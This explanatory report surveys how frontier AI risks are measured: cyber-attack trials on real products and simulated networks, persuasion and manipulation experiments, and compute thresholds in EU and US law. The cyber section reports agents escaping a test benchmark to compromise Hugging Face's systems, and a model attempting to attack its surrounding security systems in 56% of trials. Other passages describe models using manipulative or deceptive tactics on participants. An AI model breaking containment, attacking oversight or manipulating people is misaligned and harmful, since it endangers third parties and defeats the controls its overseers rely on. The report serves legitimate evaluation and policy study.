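The trials closest to the first condition used real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, told it to find new flaws and compromise both, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because a human partner normally points the AI at promising areas and stops it from wasting time on dead ends.

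Astra exploited the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. The adapted exploit ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

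Irregular, an outside company, found more mixed results. On its test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These findings can both be right. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and a day or more to work, and models tend to do better on such tasks when they can use more computation. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". Still, the findings show that the designation relied heavily on judgement. OpenAI's wording requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and its published expert-led trials cover two. OpenAI had to decide whether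 two demanding successes, plus a range of easier ones, amount to "many", because no score could settle that. Given how serious a mistake would be, its decision seems reasonable, and later tests of the second condition support it.

### Simulated networks

The second condition concerns whole attacks, which benchmarks for exploits don't cover. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests these on cyber ranges, which are expert-built simulations of networks of computers and services. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

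In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. When AISI tested a newer version, the model completed that range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both networks were undefended and the model started with access to them, so these results are better evidence of persistence and planning than of an ability to defeat good security.

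AISI designed its next range to answer that objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for a model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

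| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users should not be able to get the same help. It reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. It thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models are Critical.

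Twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's true success rate on this network above about 78%, at 95% confidence. They don't show how it would do on a different network, since every run had the same target. Progress was still fast. In April, a model completed a weakly defended network for the first time, and by November two models were reliably beating a well-defended one.

Quantitative risk models such as SaferAI's multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds. Time and cost figures help estimate the number of attacks, which pass rates don't measure. If a run costs $168, someone with $10,000 can afford about 60. The newer Astra solved no more of its runs than the older one, but its attacks cost less than half as much. A threshold based on success rates alone would not reflect this drop in cost.

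Tests that last are also getting harder to build. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, and finds that it doubles at close to the rate METR estimates for software work, about once every 4.2 months. By the time a range that takes five months to build is ready, models may therefore be able to complete tasks twice as long as its designers planned for. AISI's chief executive said that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

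### The same ability under other policies

Google's models approached its critical level over several generations. The Future of Life Institute recorded that in 2025 one of them crossed the alert threshold for helping human attackers but remained below the critical level. ConductAtlas' archive entry, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, gives the same result for a later model. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 simulated attacks it was given, and Google could no longer rule out that the model had reached the critical level. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post by Google's safety and security leads (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes the company's approach.

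Argon's perfect score can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score on Zero Energy, because different organisations built the targets and their relative difficulty hasn't been established. Google's conclusion is more cautious than OpenAI's because it leaves open whether Argon has the ability at all. The difference may be small in practice, since both companies treat a level they cannot rule out as a reason for stronger protection.

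Because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, a similar result would not by itself move one of its models into a stricter category. Anthropic does test for cyber ability, and its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes work with the firm Pattern Labs that ranged from single capture-the-flag puzzles to simulated networks. The company can still add safeguards after a worrying result, but outsiders have no stated threshold against which to check that decision.

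The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear thresholds are inherently difficult to set, because people keep finding new flaws and fixing old ones, and an advanced ability today may be routine defensive practice later. A threshold written around "hardened" systems will rise as protections improve, while one written around a fixed benchmark will not. These difficulties are a reasonable argument for leaving the threshold out, but a company without one still has to decide when a model has become too dangerous to release unprotected, so it is better to keep a threshold and revise it regularly.

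### From ability to harm

When models were weaker, a developer could argue that its model was safe because it could not carry out a serious attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out the structure of such an "inability argument", which leads step by step from test evidence to the claim that the risk is acceptable. That argument no longer works for a model like Astra, so the developer has to rely on safeguards and on facts about attackers and victims that capability tests do not measure.

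Defenders use the same models. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave Argon first to vetted defenders, without its usual guardrails, and that the model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. OpenAI had Astra write reports and repairs for the flaws it found in the expert-led trials. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a copy of its own research platform for insecure settings, and found and fixed several real problems.

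Attackers can't exploit a flaw if defenders find it first and everyone installs the fix, but often some systems go unpatched. A browser updates itself within days, while a hospital or a factory may run old software for years because an update could interrupt its work. Publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime, because they can use it to locate the flaw. AI may therefore make well-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more exposed, and a single score can't describe both effects.

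How to interpret the tests also depends on the target. OpenAI had good reason to doubt that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench showed new skill, but an unpatched machine is equally vulnerable whether the model worked out the exploit or remembered it. Tests on known flaws may be better evidence of the danger to ordinary organisations, and zero-day trials may be better evidence of the danger to well-protected infrastructure. OpenAI's thresholds are meant for severe harm, so they naturally focus on well-protected infrastructure, but many smaller attacks could also add up to a large loss.

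The laboratory may also be too kind to the attacker. AISI acknowledged that its ranges before Zero Energy had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, the rate on Cooling Tower. With five free attempts it would succeed at least once 83% of the time. If each failure instead gave the defenders an even chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out for good, the figure would fall to 46%. (The even chance is invented, but some penalty of this kind exists in any network that someone is watching.)

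OpenAI reports that on a set of short exercises from Irregular, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and 100% in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evading detection. If the same pattern holds in real attacks, evading detection is now the model's main limitation, and tests that leave it out measure what the model already does well. The strong controls in Zero Energy partly address this problem. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT) and its cyber agency (NCSC), makes the broader point that artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions, and it describes trials of models in the government's own cyber defence.

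Test results can also understate the danger. Evaluators have limited time and attempts, and OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do. A patient attacker could try many targets and needs only one to be badly defended. Cyber tests are good at showing whether a model can break into a given system, but much worse at predicting how much damage will follow once people can use the model.

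### When the test reaches a real system

Good elicitation requires a capable model, a difficult target, tools and no safeguards. This combination is dangerous if the model can reach anything outside the test, and in 2026 models being tested for cyber capabilities did reach real systems. In the case OpenAI has described, agents that were supposed to exploit the flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident, but leaving them on would have hidden part of what the models could do.

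OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The simulation measures whether a model that can break out of its test will try to, which an exploit score does not measure.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and for Astra it used an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run. Isolation makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access and a model may do worse without it. The more capable the model, the harder it is to keep a cyber test both contained and fully realistic.

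## How are persuasion and manipulation measured?

Testers learn much less when a model changes someone's mind about a tax than when it breaks into a browser, which shows that an attacker could do the same. The person may have learned something useful, or the model may have frightened or misled them. Even a successful lie may do little damage unless many other people hear it too.

### Harm without a bottleneck

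The risk models for weapons and cyberattacks depend on finding a bottleneck. Persuasion has none, because many people can already write a convincing message, and most of the harm comes from small effects on large numbers of people. A risk model for persuasion would multiply the number of people reached by the average change in their behaviour and the harm each change does, rather than multiplying the probabilities of several steps.

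In a hypothetical country with ten million voters, a campaign's chatbot talks to one million of them and persuades 2% of those to switch from one candidate to the other. The 20,000 switched votes change the margin by 40,000, or 0.4 percentage points, which would change the result only in a very close election. The model's skill affects only the 2%. The number of people it reaches depends on money, access to platforms and whether voters want to talk to it, and the other candidate may have a chatbot too.

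Persuasion also has many legitimate uses. Few people would lose anything if a model refused to help grow a dangerous virus, but a model that refused to persuade anyone couldn't draft a speech, a charity appeal or a leaflet about giving up smoking. A high persuasion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model persuades people and what it persuades them to do.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

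*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

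A shop's chatbot that sells a sleeping aid uses rational persuasion if it describes good evidence that the product works. It manipulates the customer if it hints that a caring parent would never be this tired, even if it tells no lies. It deceives the customer if it denies a known side effect. All three could lead to a sale, so sales figures would not show which one the chatbot used.

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, which occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act concentrates on outcomes. Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically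 inflict significant harm on volunteers, so they look for manipulative tactics and small changes in belief or behaviour.

### Changes in attitude

In a typical trial, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a model that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers compare the change with the change in a control group.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a language model persuasive, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

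These gains are relative, so if an ordinary model moved people by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would raise that to about 9. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would miss about a third of the effect a campaign could get by training the model for persuasion. This is another example of the elicitation problem, and it is especially serious for open-weight models.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Post-training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by producing a lot of relevant information quickly. This can mislead people even though it resembles rational persuasion, because nobody can check dozens of claims during a short chat. Developers should therefore publish an accuracy rate alongside any persuasion score, because the score alone cannot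 distinguish a well-informed model from a misleading one.

The finding on personalisation is less settled. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They note that the two studies defined and carried out personalisation differently.

A threshold for this indicator might be an average shift 10 points larger than the control group's. However, the average could hide large shifts in a few people, since a 2-point average could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in fifty moved from one end of the scale to the other. The developer would also have to set the test issues in advance, because it could otherwise get a low score by choosing ones on which people rarely change their minds.

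### Changes in behaviour

Akbulut and colleagues tested for changes in both people's answers on a scale and their behavior, because people may change their answers without changing what they do. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

After giving an initial view, about a third of participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which also argued for one side. For half of these people, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had the same kind of hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or make up facts.

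Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition, asking to speak to a financial or health adviser, or giving up some of their bonus payment to support a cause, make an investment or try a supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investments | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did best | The non-manipulative version did worse than the cards |
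| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The manipulative version beat the other two |
| Agreed to an action | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

The model had its largest effects on investment choices and its smallest on health, though this may not mean that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The cards in the health experiments were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

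Results from one country also did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, even though their beliefs were less likely to grow stronger. A developer that measured only beliefs would have underestimated the effect on their actions.

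The study reports its results as odds ratios. If 10% of card readers and 15% of chatbot users donate, the odds are 10 to 90 and 15 to 85, and the odds ratio is about 1.6. A developer could set a threshold at an odds ratio of 2 for any costly action, but should also state the absolute increase, because a ratio of 2 would raise a 10% donation rate to 18% and a 1% rate to only 2%.

These experiments cover one person having one text conversation with a model. They exclude voice and video, long relationships with companion chatbots, and effects on groups. They also exclude propaganda that a model writes for other people to spread, which could reach many people who never talk to the model.

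### Manipulative tactics and willingness to persuade

To measure process harm, the same study used another language model to search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not.

A per-response rate can understate how often users encounter manipulation. If each response independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a manipulative tactic, 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one. If the chance were 30.3%, the share would be 84%. A threshold could instead limit the share of conversations that contain a tactic, which is closer to what users experience.

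Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably mean more influence. The manipulative version used these tactics over three times as often as the other version, but in the study it had a clear advantage on only two of the twelve outcomes in the table. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting. Still, they show that a developer cannot use a count of tactics to predict how many people a model will persuade.

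A simpler test is to ask a model to persuade someone of something harmful and see whether it tries. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, four leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always tried on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful topics. By February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak.

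A model's willingness to persuade is mainly a key control indicator, because it measures whether safeguards hold and shows little about how well the model can persuade. For extreme topics, a developer could set the threshold at one attempt per thousand requests. Checking this would require a large test, since even zero attempts in 300 requests would rule out only rates above about 1%. For controversial topics, the right rate is unclear, because someone who asks for the best case against immigration may be planning to deceive voters or preparing for a school debate.

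### Comparison with human persuaders

Developers can also compare a model's persuasiveness with that of people. Early systems were no more persuasive than humans on average, and those tested against professional debaters were less persuasive. One study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compared AI with randomly chosen online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

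A framework that had chosen "more persuasive than the best humans" as an easily understood threshold would now need a new one, at least for text. That threshold is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, so one with only average skill might influence more people than a champion debater, who can hold only a few a day.

The cost of changing one mind may be a better measure. In another invented example, a canvasser and a chatbot each persuade one person in fifty, but a conversation costs $5 with the canvasser and $0.05 with the chatbot. Each changed mind then costs $250 with the canvasser and $2.50 with the chatbot, although a comparison of skill would show no difference between them. Cost already matters in practice because political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

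### Why the frameworks disagree

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded persuasion risk from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. Version 2, published in April 2025, removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

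The change fits the framework's new criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a capability must meet all five to count. Persuasion may not meet several of them, because its harms tend to build up slowly, people can often correct a false belief, and propaganda is much older than AI. It would also be hard to show that a model's arguments had caused deaths or losses on the scale that OpenAI considers severe.

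Some critics objected to the removal when Fortune (2025) reported on the new version. The main weakness of OpenAI's approach is that nothing in the framework requires the company to act if a model's ability to persuade rises sharply, since usage rules and refusals address only what a model will do. The near-zero compliance that Kowal and colleagues found suggests that refusals can work well on extreme topics. They are less useful against a campaign that asks for ordinary political arguments and sends them to millions of people.

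OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 concern training runs, so the decision on persuasion stands unless a later version of the framework reverses it.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, in a way that would reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

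In its April 2026 revision, Google recommended stronger protection against theft for models at this level, Rijo reported. It did not recommend the strictest security because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could defend itself. For much the same reasons, persuasion falls outside OpenAI's criteria altogether.

The EU Code covers a broader range of harms. METR's sample framework, which follows the Code, defines systemic risks to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Under that definition, a manipulated election could count even if nobody died and the damage couldn't be measured in money. A developer that signs the Code must therefore assess manipulation even if its own policy omits it. xAI also assesses manipulation, alongside CBRN and cyber risks, while Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it.

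The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harms are severe enough to include. Keeping a provisional threshold seems better, because researchers have shown they can measure changes in belief and behaviour, and a company with no threshold has less reason to keep measuring them.

### How Google tests for its critical level

Google's threshold is still hard to apply. A trial can show whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, but the company has to judge whether the change was "substantial" and whether it would add severe harm in the real world.

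When Google introduced the level, it told Axios that it had developed new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) says the methods in the study by Akbulut and colleagues are the foundation for its harmful manipulation tests on models including Gemini 3 Pro.

In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google described how someone might misuse the model to manipulate people, assessed the model against the critical level, and examined how well the tests drew out its abilities. Outside testers also took part. The assessment against the critical level takes up about 11 pages, compared with about five for CBRN and two for cyber.

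Google also tested how well Argon's safeguards covered dangerous requests and withstood attempts to get around them, but the sections on those tests deal only with cyber and CBRN. Manipulation therefore has a risk indicator but no matching control indicator. Gemini 3 Pro will argue for almost anything, which suggests that one is needed. Such an indicator would be harder to design than a filter for virology questions, because an honest advertisement and a manipulative one can make the same request in nearly the same words.

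## Why is training compute used as a proxy for risk?

All the tests described so far need a working model, and many also need experts, a laboratory or thousands of volunteers. Regulators can't demand them for every model, so they need an easier way to choose which models to test, preferably before training begins. The EU and California both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

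### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. For each token, the computer first calculates the model's prediction, which takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The computer then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

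training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many models use only some of them, and the estimate should include only those. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token needs about a tenth of the compute that the formula would give using all 400 billion.

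The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, so 16,000 of them running for 70 days at 40% of that speed would also perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

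The Commission allows an error of 30% in estimates of training compute. This makes no difference for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, but a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could actually have used slightly more than the threshold.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The EU's figure is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. It also includes the computation used to generate training data that the developer keeps private. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The figure excludes computation used for safety tests and failed experiments.

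Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much and measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a burden. This simplification was reasonable at the time but has become less safe. Erben and colleagues found that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened as developers relied more on other methods.

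### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler base their main argument on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have observed across many models. As training compute increases, a model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, falls fairly predictably. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and more people are likely to rely on it.

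Compute is also practical to regulate. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a model will need before they start. The Commission expects them to estimate the amount in advance and to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. An early estimate gives developers time to protect the model against theft during training, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test.

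Training compute is fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could train a model to fail a particular benchmark while keeping the underlying ability, but using less compute with the same methods would produce a worse model. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. Erben and colleagues caution that the EU may lack the legal power to obtain those records, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to confirm its figures.

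Finally, training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for the main training run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. A high threshold therefore exempts most startups and university researchers without a separate rule for them.

Training compute's weakness as a proxy is the number of imperfect steps between it and risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability, and ability predicts risk. In a hypothetical case where each step had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). The last step is especially imprecise because risk also depends on attackers, defences and safeguards.

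Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one of them, as Erben and colleagues report. The capability thresholds in company frameworks mostly concern particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or finding flaws in a browser. A regulator that knows a model's training compute can make a reasonable guess about its general ability, but not about whether it has crossed one of those thresholds.

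For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute to be only a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold should undergo tests and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They would allow some precautions during training, such as stronger security, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. EU law already treats large websites in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society, but its size does not determine what it must do about them.

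Without a compute threshold, regulators would have to test every model or use some other rule to choose which ones to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no serious danger, at a cost only the largest companies could afford.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status |
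|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers can contest their classification | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million in training compute | Vetoed in September 2024 |
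| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million in training compute, with a separate rule for distilled models | Signed in December 2025, with agreed changes to bring it closer to SB 53 |

The EU has a lower threshold than the American laws but more ways to correct wrong classifications. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this with evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is less capable than presumed. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

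The developer cannot avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the classification depends on the hazard. Safeguards matter later, when the developer has to show how it is managing the risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's abilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

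A company that modifies someone else's model normally has no such duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, but it lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can itself change the threshold as technology develops.

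The United States was the first country to put a compute threshold into force. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) traces it to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

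CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often set a high training-compute threshold. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the state's definitions need updating. A federal threshold could be harder to correct, since Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore argues that a federal law should let an agency change which models and developers it covers.

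### Does less compute mean less danger?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and that some of Hooker's challenges are relevant, but they think the critique lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and describes existing laws inaccurately. In their view, a crude measure can still work as a first filter if crossing the threshold mainly leads to closer scrutiny. This argument is more persuasive for low-risk models above the threshold, which face only some extra testing, than for dangerous models below it, which may never receive that scrutiny.

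Such models are likely to become more common because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls threefold every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in just over two years. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶. Extra computation while it answers could raise its performance further without adding to its training compute.

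A regulator could lower the threshold as compute requirements fall, but this would cover more small developers and make the tests more expensive to oversee. Heim and Koessler suggest that the threshold may not need to fall as fast, because society can also adapt. For example, the ability to exploit flaws in today's browsers will be less dangerous if browser makers have fixed those flaws by the time smaller developers acquire it.

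Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. To notice new dangers when they first appear, regulators should focus on the largest models and raise the threshold as those models grow. Efficiency gains are then less of a problem, because the biggest developers benefit from them too. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold over time. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, and Erben and colleagues identify the choice between them as an unsettled question for the EU.

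Training compute also does not measure a model's safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below California's threshold, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator would need key control indicators to detect this difference.

### Distilled and specialised models

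Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so the smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. The EU's guidelines let developers leave that compute out of the smaller model's total, although they must count the compute used to generate any private training data.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write two trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this step uses about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on those tokens and eight trillion others, which takes another 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold because it excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

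There is a reasonable case for this exclusion, since without it a tiny model for summarising emails might count as a systemic risk because of the model it was distilled from. The parent model has usually crossed the threshold, so its developer should already have tested it for the most dangerous abilities. But the smaller model may have a different developer and weaker safeguards, and it may keep much of one dangerous ability while losing many harmless ones. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk if it learns of the danger. New York's legislators addressed the problem more directly by covering some distilled models in the bill they passed.

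Biden's order gave specialised biological models a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the general one, and by mid-2024 researchers estimated that one model had crossed it. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good proxy for risk in these models. Tools for a particular biological task need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many more organisations can build them, and data quality matters more to what they can do. There is also much less evidence that they follow scaling laws.

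The EU's compute rules would probably miss these tools altogether. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, for example a model of physical systems trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Lee's proposal to tie safeguards to specific hazardous abilities seems better suited to these tools, though someone would still have to decide which tools to test.

### Too many models to examine

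A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers use more compute. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow by the end of 2028.

They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this amount among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

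| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

These counts are worldwide, so they include some models that developers may never release in Europe. But the data cover only notable models and leave out modified versions, which could make the forecast too low.

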